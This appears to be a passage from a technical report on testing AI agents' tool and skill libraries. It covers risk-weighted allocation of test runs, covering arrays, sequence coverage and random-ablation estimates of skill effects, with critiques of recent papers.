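Suppose that each item in the 200-item library has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and that each run of a faulty item has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. An undetected fault costs $10,000 in an item that takes irreversible actions, $1,000 in one that makes reversible changes and $100 in one that only reads information. These invented figures give exposures of $1,000, $100 and $10 per item, or $15,500 for the library. The table compares several ways to spend the 10,000 runs.

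| Allocation | Runs per irreversible item (10 items) | Runs per reversible item (40 items) | Runs per read-only item (150 items) | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | $9,401 |
| In proportion to exposure | 645 | 65 | 6 | $3,520 |
| Best allocation | 384 | 154 | 0 | $2,572 |
| Best allocation with at least ten runs each | 354 | 124 | 10 | $2,805 |

An irreversible item has ten times the exposure of a reversible one, but the best allocation gives it only 2.5 times as many runs. The proportional rule gives too many runs to the ten irreversible items and leaves the 40 reversible ones with more than half of their original exposure.

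The best allocation leaves the 150 read-only items untested because c is about $21 and their exposure is only $10. This result depends heavily on the assumption that each run has a 1% chance of revealing a fault. If the chance were 2%, the read-only items would get 15 runs each, the reversible ones 131 and the irreversible ones 246. Leaving the read-only items untested also means that if the company has underestimated the danger of one, testing will not reveal the mistake.

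A minimum number of runs protects against such mistakes. In this example, requiring ten runs for every item would raise the remaining exposure by about $230, or 9%. Ten runs have only about a 10% chance of finding a fault that appears in 1% of runs, but a 97% chance of finding one that appears in 30%, so they will catch most tools that are plainly broken. Narayanan and Nagaraj also set minimums, but as a baseline for later monitoring. They require at least 500 samples of an agent's written reasoning in the highest risk tier, 200 in the middle tier and 50 in the lowest.

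The logarithm also reduces the effect of errors in subjective scores. If an irreversible fault cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the best allocation would give each irreversible item 753 runs instead of 384, so a hundredfold error in the estimate would change the number of runs by a factor of about two. Errors matter most for items close to c, where they affect whether an item gets tested at all.

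Rare faults are a more serious problem, because a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of appearing in 384. Repeating one task 384 times will also miss any fault that only a different task triggers. Tests designed to provoke the failure are usually better than repeated runs. Yang and colleagues, for example, made tools return errors.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. A company that could not survive losing $1 million should give that loss extra weight or require a person to approve the action. Approval can reduce the risk without using any test runs.

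### Choosing tests for each kind of failure

A number of runs does not tell developers what the tests should look for. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, addresses this question for large language models in fields such as healthcare and finance. The framework, published in January 2026, has six categories of risk, each with its own tests:

| Risk | Example of a test |
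|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Compare answers with facts that experts have listed |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Ask for a diagnosis and check that the assistant refuses |
| Privacy and security | Plant fictitious personal details and try to extract them |
| Bias | Change only a person's age, gender or ethnicity and compare the answers |
| Instability after changes | Repeat a fixed set of tests when the model, prompts or documents change |
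| Deliberate misuse | Search for attacks and turn successful ones into repeatable tests |

Zhou also divides the software into three layers: the filters that block forbidden requests and answers, the code that writes prompts and retrieves documents, and the application around them. Developers can then test the layer most directly responsible for each risk. Features that influence clinical work or access sensitive data get extensive tests, while a feature that only rephrases documentation can start with lighter tests and monitoring.

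The framework's case study is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, so most of the tests examine text. A company whose agent makes payments would need to add tests for wrong actions, such as paying the right amount to the wrong account. Zhou notes that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organizations, and that it includes no specific metrics or thresholds. It is useful as a checklist, but the company still has to decide how many times to run each test and what result is good enough.

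### Scoring sets of tools

Scoring tools one at a time misses harmful combinations, such as a tool that reads private files and one that sends data over the internet. Risk-based testing can cover combinations, because Felderer and Schieferdecker define a risk item as anything of value under test, which can include a pair of tools. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) scores a sequence of skills by multiplying the probability that the agent follows it by the probability that it then causes harm.

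A company could instead give every tool the score of the most dangerous set it belongs to. But its library has 50 items that can change something, and most of the 150 read-only items could probably form a harmful pair with at least one of them. Nearly everything would then score high, so the ranking would no longer help.

Adding a few selected pairs to the list as separate items is more practical. A scanner such as SkillReact can suggest candidates, and a person can remove the false alarms. If the company in the example above adds 20 pairs with an exposure of $100 each, the best allocation gives each pair 110 runs. Each irreversible item gets 340 runs instead of 384, and each reversible item gets 110 instead of 154. The 20 pairs use 2,200 runs, more than a fifth of the budget, but they are only 0.1% of the 19,900 pairs in the library.

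## Covering combinations with few tests

Testing twenty hand-picked pairs leaves 19,880 others that nobody has tested on purpose. Combinatorial interaction testing uses a small set of tests that together include every combination up to a certain size. The set can be small because each test contains many combinations at once.

### How a covering array works

Developers first list the factors that might affect a result and the values each factor can take. A factor could be the model, with three values, or a tool, with the values "on" and "off". A configuration gives every factor one value. A t-way interaction is a combination of values for t factors, so "email on, payment off" is a 2-way interaction. A covering array of strength t is a set of configurations in which every t-way interaction appears at least once.

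An agent with four tools that developers can switch on or off has 16 possible configurations. The tools form six pairs, and each pair has four settings, which makes 24 two-way interactions. Five configurations are enough to cover them all. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, print an array of this size, which looks like this for four common tools:

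| Test | Search | Calendar | Email | Payment | New interactions | Total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | off | off | off | on | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | off | off | on | off | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | off | on | off | off | 4 | 21 |
| 5 | on | off | off | off | 3 | 24 |

Any two tool columns contain all four combinations of on and off. For example, search and payment are both on in test 1 and both off in tests 3 and 4. Only payment is on in test 2, and only search is on in test 5.

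Testers use rules called constraints to exclude configurations that make no sense. For example, there is little point in testing a report-writing skill with the file converter it depends on switched off. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. These form 36 configurations, and a rule that Linux with Internet Explorer cannot use a local network removes two of them. Nine of the remaining 34 cover every pair of values. No smaller set could, because the operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs and each test covers only one of them.

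Developers should give the constraints to the program that generates the array rather than delete forbidden tests afterwards, because a deleted test may have been the only one that contained a particular allowed pair. Constraints can also imply others. If the report skill needs the converter and the converter needs a file reader, then the report skill also needs the file reader, even if nobody has written that rule down.

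### How many factors a failure involves

A covering array of strength 2 can miss a failure that needs three factors, so the method's value depends on how many factors real failures involve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a program that fails only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. Testing every pair of values could reveal this fault, which testing one factor at a time could miss.

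NIST researchers investigated the question in a series of studies from 1999 to 2004, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*. SigmaZone's *Covering Arrays*, part of the manual for a commercial testing tool, lists a 2001 analysis of 15 years of medical-device recalls and a 2002 paper on applying the design of experiments to software. A 2004 study examined faults in a large distributed database. Qin and colleagues report the following ranges from this research:

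| Factors needed to trigger the fault | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29–82% |
| 2 | 6–47% |
| 3 | 2–19% |
| 4 | 1–7% |

By their account, testing all pairs could detect more than 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. It calls this pattern the interaction rule and says that, within reason, testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations is "effectively exhaustive".

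The rule summarizes past failures, and the wide ranges show how much programs differ. It also depends on failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that needs seven unusual conditions will rarely occur, so it is less likely to appear in bug reports.

Ordinary tests already cover many combinations by accident. In NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples*, a conventionally designed test suite for spacecraft control software covered 94% of pairs and 83% of triples, but only 54% of 5-way combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues recommend measuring partial coverage when a complete array is impractical. A company can therefore check which pairs its existing tests miss before it designs new tests.

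### Why covering arrays stay small

The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of factors, but the size of a covering array rises slowly. NIST gives the size of a t-way array as proportional to vᵗ log n for n factors with v values each.

Random configurations show why. A particular t-way interaction appears in a random configuration with probability 1/vᵗ, because each of its t factors must take one value out of v. The probability that N configurations all miss it is (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ. There are vᵗ × C(n, t) interactions, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n, so the expected number of missing interactions is

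vᵗ × C(n, t) × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ

When this number is below one, at least one set of N configurations must have no gaps. Solving for N gives roughly

N ≈ vᵗ × ln(vᵗ × C(n, t))

C(n, t) grows approximately as nᵗ, and the logarithm turns that power into a multiple of log n. For the library of 200 tools and skills, each either on or off, the exact calculation gives these figures:

| Strength | Interactions to cover | Configurations that are certainly enough | Runs at ten each |
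|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,600 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 10.5 million | 122 | 1,220 |
| 4 | 1.03 billion | 322 | 3,220 |
| 6 | 5.3 trillion | 1,861 | 18,610 |

These are upper limits, and a good generator needs fewer configurations. Adding values to a factor increases the number of configurations much more than adding factors does. Two factors with ten values each require at least 100 configurations, however many other factors there are. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten, but it has generated test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

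Finding the smallest possible array is usually too difficult, as IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* explains, so practical tools look for one that is nearly as small. ACTS, a free program from NIST, uses a method called IPOG, which starts with every combination of values for the first t factors and then adds the other factors one at a time. For each new factor, it gives each existing configuration the value that covers the most missing interactions, then adds configurations only for interactions that are still missing. Microsoft's PICT builds one complete configuration at a time, also choosing values that cover as many missing interactions as it can.

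If the budget may run out before all the tests are run, their order matters. Testers can reorder a finished array or generate the configurations in order of priority. A simple rule is to run next whichever test covers the most interactions not yet tested. In the example with four tools, the first three tests cover 17 of the 24 interactions, or 71%.

Qin and colleagues checked whether this kind of coverage predicts how many faults tests find. They generated 295,624 test suites for eight open-source programs with known faults and compared several measures that testers can calculate without running the software. The best predictor was the share of value combinations a suite covers, particularly combinations of three. On average it accounted for about 59% of the variation in fault detection, but the figure ranged from zero to about 95% across 32 test scenarios, which used different programs and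 different shares of each program's parameters. Suite size probably explains part of the relationship, because the suites had 2 to 50 tests, and larger suites cover more combinations and find more faults.

### Making every pair available

For pairs of on/off factors, mathematicians know the exact minimum. Katona, and independently Kleitman and Spencer, proved in 1973 that N configurations can cover at most

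C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

factors, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ten configurations can cover 126 items and 11 can cover 210, so the company's 200 items need 11. A twelfth configuration would be enough for up to 462 items.

In Kleitman and Spencer's construction, all 200 items are on in the first configuration. Each item is also on in exactly four of the other ten configurations, and no two items have the same four. There are 210 ways to choose four configurations from ten, enough for 200 items.

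This covers all four settings of any pair. Both items are on in the first configuration. Since their sets of four differ, each item is on in some configuration where the other is off. Together the two sets contain at most eight configurations, so both items are off in at least two of the ten.

Testing the 11 configurations takes more than 11 runs, because the agent needs tasks to attempt in each one. With 50 tasks and ten runs of each, the array would take 5,500 runs, more than half the company's budget.

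The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it covers pairs that are available together, whether or not the agent uses both items. The first configuration is the complete library, so any ordinary test with everything switched on already makes all 19,900 pairs available. If the agent moves a calendar entry with two tools, the other 198 affect the test only through their names and descriptions. The other ten configurations mainly show what happens when items are missing.

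This can still be useful. An agent may do better when a distracting description is removed, or fail because a skill depends on a converter that is switched off. But the array does not show whether two tools work together, because the agent may never use both in the same run.

### Using every pair

To test whether tools work together, the company needs tasks that use them together. Say that each task uses five tools, which form ten pairs. Every tool has to meet 199 others and can meet only four of them in each task, so it must appear in at least 50 tasks. For 200 tools, that makes 10,000 appearances. Each task provides five, so the company needs at least 2,000 tasks. This argument gives the Schönheim bound, which for n tools and k tools per task is

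tasks ≥ ⌈(n/k) × ⌈(n − 1)/(k − 1)⌉⌉

At ten runs per task, the 2,000 tasks would take 20,000 runs, twice the company's budget. Reviewing the tasks at half an hour each, the minimum in SkillsBench, would add 1,000 hours. These figures are optimistic because they hold only if any five tools can form a sensible task and the agent uses the intended five.

With longer tasks that use ten tools each, the bound falls to 460 tasks, or 4,600 runs. But each run would cost more and have more chances to go wrong, and a failed run would leave 45 pairs of tools as possible causes.

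Limiting which tools are available together saves runs more reliably. If the harness divides the library into ten groups of 20 and never gives an agent more than one group, only 1,900 pairs remain to be tested. For each group, 21 five-tool tasks can cover all the pairs, so the whole library needs 210 tasks. The company should also test that the harness keeps the groups apart.

If the library can't be split, the company can limit its tests to the riskier pairs. The ten irreversible and 40 reversible items form 1,225 pairs, which require at least 130 tasks. To test the irreversible items with the 150 read-only ones, the company can divide the irreversible items into five groups of two and the read-only items into 50 groups of three. Combining each group of two with each group of three takes 250 tasks.

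| What the tests cover | Pairs | Approximate number of tasks | Runs at ten each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair in the library | 19,900 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Pairs within ten separate groups of 20 | 1,900 | 210 | 2,100 |
| Pairs of items that can change something | 1,225 | 130 | 1,300 |
| The same, plus each irreversible item with each read-only item | 2,725 | 380 | 3,800 |

The plan in the last row uses 38% of the budget and leaves out 17,175 pairs. Some of these pairs may be dangerous even when both tools count as read-only, such as a tool that reads private files paired with one that searches the web. The company should add such pairs by hand.

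The test set should also include pairs of skills that do the same job. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the skills that Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimated that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another with the same purpose. They sampled 3,754 of 822,109 candidate pairs, asked a language model which ones did the same job, and ran 312 of the confirmed pairs on three models.

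Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original skill by 19.9 percentage points, while adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points. The agents still completed as many tasks, so a verifier that checked only completion would have found no problem. In one run, the original skill told the agent to save a note without committing any changes to the code's version history. With a similar skill installed, the agent used that one instead and committed the work. Tests of similar skills therefore need verifiers that check the rules each skill is supposed to enforce.

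The main experiments cost about $5,550, or roughly $18 per pair. At that rate, testing all 19,900 pairs in the company's library would cost about $354,000, so it makes sense to select pairs by similarity first. Yan and colleagues also tried a guard that stopped the agent when it first tried to read the similar skill, and the agent switched to the original in 96% of cases. Developers can treat such a rule as a constraint and test it instead of every pair it separates.

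### Testing the order of tool calls

An ordinary covering array ignores order, so looking up an account and then paying it counts as the same pair as paying it and then looking it up. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) addresses failures that result from a series of inputs or events.

A sequence covering array is a set of sequences that together contain every t events in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For pairs, a list of all the events and the same list reversed are always enough. For triples, 88 sequences are enough for 200 tools, by the same random argument as before. NIST's *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* extends the idea to combinations of values that occur one after another, since a system's response can depend on the state left by earlier inputs.

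These numbers are small because each sequence contains all 200 events. A task that uses only five tools covers ten of the 39,800 ordered pairs. Each tool has to come before and after every other tool, so the minimum doubles to 4,000 tasks, or 40,000 runs if each task is run ten times.

Developers also cannot set the order directly, because the agent chooses its own next step. They can write tasks that lead naturally to a certain order, or start the run in the state that an earlier call would have left. To check what an agent does after a payment, for example, they can start with the payment already in the records. The ten irreversible tools form only 90 ordered pairs, so testing each pair ten times would take 900 runs. Developers can use constraints to exclude orders that the software makes impossible, such as cancelling a booking that does not exist yet. They should keep orders that are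 possible but wrong in the test set, because an agent may choose them.

Some evidence suggests that order matters within a model too. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes digit-processing skills trained into the weights of language models. On their own, 70 of 72 trained versions would have passed a test, but every ordered pair interfered when a model had to use both skills in one call. The paper suggests testing ordered pairs and using separate calls for those that fail. Agent skills are usually text or code, so this result is a reason to test pairs in both orders, but not an estimate of how often they will fail.

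### Combinatorial tests of machine-learning systems

Researchers have applied combinatorial methods to machine learning, mostly by varying a model's inputs. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, a project with Virginia Tech, gives the example of a self-driving car that must handle combinations of lighting, rain, pedestrians and road markings. The project measures how well test data cover such combinations, because conventional measures of program coverage are inadequate for many AI-enabled systems. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, by Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, applies combinatorial methods to language models that answer multiple-choice questions.

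In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) try to predict the results of larger combinations from those of smaller ones. Their system changes images or text in several ways, such as blurring and brightening a picture, and measures how often a model still gives the right answer. If the changes act independently, their success rates multiply, so a model that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate changes should be right 50.4% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) when all three occur together.

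The system runs every test with one or two changes and compares the results with this prediction. If the changes are not independent, it trains a statistical model on the results to estimate what three or four changes will do. In experiments on five image and language tasks, it estimated average robustness with less than 7% error and used 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing everything.

Treating a result as a success rate suits agents, whose results vary between runs. But the method saves work only on combinations of three or more. It starts from test results for every pair, and the company in the example has too many pairs to test them all. Its check for independence also requires more than 81 runs per combination when the success rate is 90%, so 19,900 pairs would need at least 1.6 million runs. An error of 7% in an average can also hide a few combinations that fail badly, which testers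 most want to find.

### Whether the method suits agents

No published study appears to have applied covering arrays to an AI agent's tool or skill library. The closest work covers simpler features. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a measure of the share of tools that tests call at least once. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) checks which agents can use which tools and which agents can pass work to one another, a total of 403 requirements for 49 agents and 47 tools. Tests can satisfy either measure without using a given pair of tools together.

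The interaction rule also may not hold for agents, because it is based on failures in conventional software. In a conventional program, a factor usually matters only where the code refers to it. But a language model reads all its tool descriptions together, and any of them could affect its next step.

Some of the closest evidence comes from *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026), which tested all 32 on/off combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require several facts, adding up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in average scores. The same formula still explained 87.2% when it predicted each combination from the other 31. Including an effect for every pair of components improved the fit to 93.7% but made the predictions worse, at 74.8%.

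This fits the idea that most effects involve few factors but doesn't strongly support it. Tool use accounted for 70% of the total effect, so much of the formula's accuracy comes from the large difference between agents with and without tools. With 32 configurations, Liu could not estimate ten pairwise effects precisely. The data also contained a possible three-way interaction, although its confidence interval only just excluded zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same in every configuration tested, so the pattern may not apply to stronger models. Average scores can also miss the rare failures that concern a company most.

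Randomness weakens the guarantee of a covering array. In conventional software, one test of a faulty combination is often enough, because the program fails whenever the conditions are met. If two agent tools fail together in 30% of runs, a single run will usually miss the problem. Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the combination of tools. An agent that normally fails 10% of its runs would produce about 2,000 failures in the 20,000-run plan, and testers would have to work out which ones came from interactions.

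An array does not show which pair caused a failure, and a configuration with 80 items on has 3,160 candidate pairs. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) mentions a type called a locating array, which researchers have used to screen wireless networks. The configurations in a locating array are chosen so that the pattern of failed tests points to the faulty combination. This works best when the same combination fails every time. To estimate how much each item changes an agent's pass rate, developers can switch items off at random over many runs.

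One failure can also hide another. If an agent was supposed to use five tools but stopped after the second, the test covered only one of the ten pairs. In the array of 11 configurations, about 7% of pairs are enabled together only when the whole library is enabled. If one bad skill makes the agent fail in that configuration, developers learn little about those pairs. They should calculate coverage from logs of what the agent did, and repeat the affected tests after fixing the first fault.

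*M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, shows how much the guarantee also depends on which factors testers choose. If they treat altered images as the values of one factor and altered questions as the values of another, covering all pairs means testing every image with every question. If they make the type of alteration and its strength separate factors, they can use a smaller array, but it may miss some pairs of image and question. A company that records only whether each tool is on or off would similarly miss a fault that depends on the wording of a request or an expired login.

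To detect missing factors in conventional software, NIST recommends measuring how many branches of the program the tests reach, where a branch is a point at which the code can take different paths. If a covering array leaves many branches untouched, the testers have probably omitted a factor or a value. This check works for the code of the tools and the harness, but not for the model's choice of tool, because that decision isn't written in ordinary code.

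Covering arrays work better for settings that developers control directly. For instance, a company might want to test three models, three states of the skill library (absent, descriptions only and complete), two harnesses, tools that work or return errors, and users who are logged in or out. There are 72 possible configurations (3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2), but nine are enough to cover every pair of values from different settings. Running 50 tasks ten times in each of the nine would take 4,500 runs, instead of the 36,000 needed for all 72.

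## Measuring many skills at once by switching them off at random

Developers can estimate how much each skill changes the pass rate by switching every skill on or off at random before each run, independently of the others. Each run then provides evidence about every skill. A comparison with and without the whole library, as in *The Regression Tax*, does not show the effect of each skill, and neither does a covering array.

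This is a form of factorial experiment, in which researchers vary several factors together instead of one at a time. The estimated effect of a skill is

effect = pass rate with the skill on − pass rate with the skill off

The other skills are on about equally often in both groups of runs, so their effects roughly cancel out. If the skill is on in n₁ runs and off in n₀, with pass rates p₁ and p₀, the variance of the estimate is

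p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ≤ ¼ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

and its square root is the standard error. Here is an invented example with three skills and 50 runs of each combination:

| Invoice skill | Currency skill | Report skill | Passes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 25 |
| on | off | off | 36 |
| off | on | off | 26 |
| on | on | off | 34 |
| off | off | on | 21 |
| on | off | on | 31 |
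| off | on | on | 20 |
| on | on | on | 31 |

The agent passes 132 of 200 runs (66%) with the invoice skill on and 92 of 200 (46%) with it off, so the skill's effect is +20 percentage points. The same calculation gives −1 for the currency skill and −9 for the report skill. The standard error of each effect is at most five points, so the margin of error is about ten. The invoice skill clearly helps, but the report skill's −9 could be chance.

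Testing each skill alone against an agent with no skills would take 800 runs for the same precision, with 200 runs for the agent without skills and 200 for each of the three skills. With 200 skills, this approach would take 40,200 runs, but the random design would still need 400.

If the company tested all 200 of its items this way in its 10,000 runs, the standard error for each would be about one point. But most skills matter for only a few tasks. A skill that lowers the pass rate by 20 points on 5% of tasks has an average effect of one point, which noise would hide. If developers looked only at the 500 or so runs of those tasks, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and they could detect the 20-point loss. Developers should decide which tasks belong to which skill before they see the results. They should also retest any skill that looks harmful, because a 5% significance test on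 200 harmless skills will flag about ten of them.

The random library also differs from the real one because only about 100 items are on at a time. Keeping each item on in 90% of runs is more realistic but raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.7 points. Neither version will detect a payment tool that makes a costly mistake once in a thousand runs.

### Skills that duplicate or need each other

Removing one skill at a time from the full library can make useful skills look worthless. If two skills contain the same useful advice, removing either one changes nothing. Switching skills off at random reveals their value in the runs where only one of them is on.

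Dependencies are a different problem. For example, removing a file converter also breaks the report skill that uses it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, address this within a single skill, measuring the value of each rule, example or script. They test only versions in which every remaining part still has the other parts it needs. They also compare deleting a part with replacing it with neutral text of the same length, which separates the value of its content from the effect of a longer prompt. Their basic method would take 40,800 runs for a skill with 50 parts. They reduce this to about 1,860 by using the same eight tasks for each series of comparisons and stopping when the score is close to that of the full skill.

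When an agent has only a few components, developers can choose which combinations to test instead of drawing them at random. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) studies four components of a coding agent using eight of the 16 possible combinations. This design separates each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, but it cannot separate the effects of some pairs from each other.

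Even accurate separate scores may not identify the best combination. In *Learning from Research* (2026), replacing a set of skills that scored 75.4% on its own with one that scored 73.7% raised the combined agent's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. The difference is about seven runs out of 171, so it could be chance.

### ASSAY

In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SkillReact, use random switching to improve a skill library. Their system, ASSAY, works with short written rules learned automatically from earlier tasks. The harness puts all the rules in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to open them.

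ASSAY draws 12 random selections of skills, called masks, and each skill has a 40% chance of being included in each mask. The agent attempts 15 development tasks once under each mask, for 180 runs per model. For every skill and task, ASSAY subtracts the pass rate without the skill from the pass rate with it. A skill is on in about five of the 12 masks, so each difference compares about five runs with the skill to about seven without it.

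ASSAY uses these scores in two stages. First, it edits the library. If a skill's best and worst scores differ by at least 0.40, a language model rewrites it as two skills with different conditions for use, and ASSAY keeps the rewrite only if the pass rate on the 15 tasks doesn't fall. It then removes skills whose average effect is close to zero and merges near-duplicates. Second, when a new task arrives, ASSAY finds the eight development tasks with the most similar wording, averages each skill's scores on them, and hides skills that average below −0.10. If fewer than 30 skills would remain, it shows the whole library instead.

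The researchers tested ASSAY on AppWorld, which simulates apps for email, shopping and payments, and on the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. The table gives success rates without skills and with ASSAY:

| Model | AppWorld, normal (168 tasks) | AppWorld, challenge (417 tasks) | τ-bench retail (115 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% → 77.4% | 52.5% → 66.4% | 62.6% → 62.6% |
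| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1% → 83.3% | 47.0% → 69.3% | 63.9% → 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% → 75.6% | 50.4% → 64.0% | 68.0% → 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% → 71.4% | 30.2% → 41.0% | 60.3% → 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% → 88.7% | 81.1% → 85.4% | 73.9% → 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% → 89.3% | 70.3% → 75.3% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% → 81.0% | 49.4% → 54.9% | 65.2% → 73.9% |

Only part of the improvement comes from measuring skills. For GPT-5.1 on the normal tasks, five templates the researchers wrote by hand added 6.0 points, editing the library added 2.0, and hiding skills for each task added 7.5, or about 13 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues saw scores on 500 tasks vary by up to six points between identical runs, so the 7.5-point gain is encouraging but not conclusive.

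The paper's success rates for GPT-5.1 on the challenge tasks are also inconsistent. They are 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% at the three levels of difficulty, but the overall rate is given as 66.4%, which is impossible because an average cannot be lower than all of its parts.

### Do most skills help on some tasks and hurt on others?

Wang and colleagues report that more than 90% of GPT-5.1's 103 skills had scores that differed by at least 0.40 between tasks. They conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. One rule, to match names to contacts before requesting money, scored +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses and −0.67 on tasks that used a single app. Its average was −0.03, so a test of average effects would have missed both the benefit and the harm.

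Noise alone would produce similar numbers. With a skill on in five runs and off in seven, the standard deviation of a score can be as high as √(¼ × (1/5 + 1/7)), or 0.29. Among 15 independent scores with that much noise, the highest and lowest will differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, or 1.0. The threshold of 0.40 is far below this, and the contact rule's range of 1.17 is only slightly above it. Tasks that the agent nearly always passes or fails have less noise, but even if only seven of the 15 tasks varied, the expected range would be about 0.8.

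The paper's appendix acknowledges the problem. In its simulation, about 100% of skills with no effect reached the threshold, and a test of a single score had only a 38.5% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30. The researchers therefore rely on six other pieces of evidence, most of which noise could also explain:

| Evidence | What noise alone would produce |
|---|---|
| ASSAY hid 96% of the affected skills only on some tasks | Random scores also vary from task to task |
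| Hidden skills scored 0.147 lower than the others | ASSAY hides skills because they score low, so there must be a gap |
| Some skills had a positive average but a negative score for a particular task | This is common in random scores |
| In 7 of 13 rewritten skills, the two versions differed by at least 0.05 | An average of 15 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.075 |
| Scores kept their sign in 70–71% of resampled data, compared with 50% by chance | About 75% |
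| Hiding the highest-scoring skills instead lowered performance by 4.7 points | No consistent drop |

The 50% baseline in the fifth row is wrong because resampled scores vary around the original estimate, not zero. If the original score is positive by luck, most resampled scores will be positive too.

The last row is better evidence because it uses results on new tasks. Together with the gain from hiding low-scoring skills, it suggests the scores contain some useful information. But it doesn't show that 90% of skills have opposite effects on different tasks.

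There is also too little data to separate the skills. For each task, ASSAY calculates 103 scores from 12 results, so two skills that were on in nearly the same masks get nearly the same score. A stronger test would repeat the experiment with new masks and check whether the same skills hurt on the same tasks. According to the appendix, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 would rise to 98% with 50 masks. That would take 750 runs per model, which is 7.5% of the company's budget.

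*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious rule for removing skills while a model is still in training. Its system, TrackRL, also switches skills on and off at random, compares runs of the same task, and gives more weight to comparisons with more runs. It removes a skill as harmful only when there is enough evidence and the upper end of the confidence interval for the skill's effect is below zero. TrackRL also records how often the model succeeds without the skill, which helps distinguish a useless skill from one the model no longer needs, since both can have an effect near zero.

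### Estimating the effects of pairs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, extend random switching to pairs. Their system chooses skills for a task, switches some of them off at random, and fits the model

score = task level + Σ γᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + noise

If q is the probability that a chosen skill stays on, then xᵢ is 1 − q when skill i is on, −q when it is off, and 0 when the system did not choose it. Subtracting q makes each xᵢ average zero, which keeps the effects of pairs separate from those of single skills. γᵢ is the average effect of skill i when used with the skills that usually accompany it. βᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having skills i and j on together, so a negative value means they interfere.

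The method assumes that combinations of three or more skills have no extra effects and that every pair appears together in some runs. It also assumes that a skill's effect is the same for every task, which conflicts with ASSAY's central claim. If the effects differ, βᵢⱼ can hide a pair that helps on one kind of task and hurts on another.

The larger difficulty is the amount of data. A library of 200 skills has 200 single effects and 19,900 pair effects, or 20,100 unknowns, and the company has only 10,000 runs. For one pair, the variance is approximately

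σ² / (N × π × q² × (1 − q)²)

where N is the number of runs, π is the share of them in which the system chooses both skills, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that the agent gets ten of the 200 skills at random for each task. A particular pair will then come up in about 23 of the 10,000 runs. With q = 0.8 and σ = 0.5, the standard error is about 66 percentage points, so the estimate is useless. Setting q to 0.5 reduces it only to 42.

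SkillSmith handles this by assuming at first that most pair effects are close to zero and moving an estimate away from zero only when the data are strong enough. This prevents extreme estimates, but a value near zero may only mean that the pair has rarely appeared. Even a small library has this problem. In one experiment, the final library had 14 skills, which form 91 pairs, while the training sets for two benchmarks had only 24 and 11 questions.

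With the model Qwen3.5-122B, SkillSmith answered 72.2% of the questions about US Treasury documents, compared with 63.9% for an earlier method that edits only skills. But SkillSmith also repairs tools and remembers failed edits, which may explain some of the gain. When the researchers turned off the part that uses estimated pair effects, they also turned off other ways of choosing and removing skills, so the experiment doesn't show how much those estimates contributed.

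Developers can often find a harmful pair of skills without estimating the effect of every pair. Suppose two skills are harmless apart but lower the pass rate by 30 percentage points together. If each is on at random half the time, each will lower the pass rate by 15 points on average. Developers can therefore shortlist the skills with negative average effects and test only the pairs among them, which is 45 pairs for a shortlist of ten.

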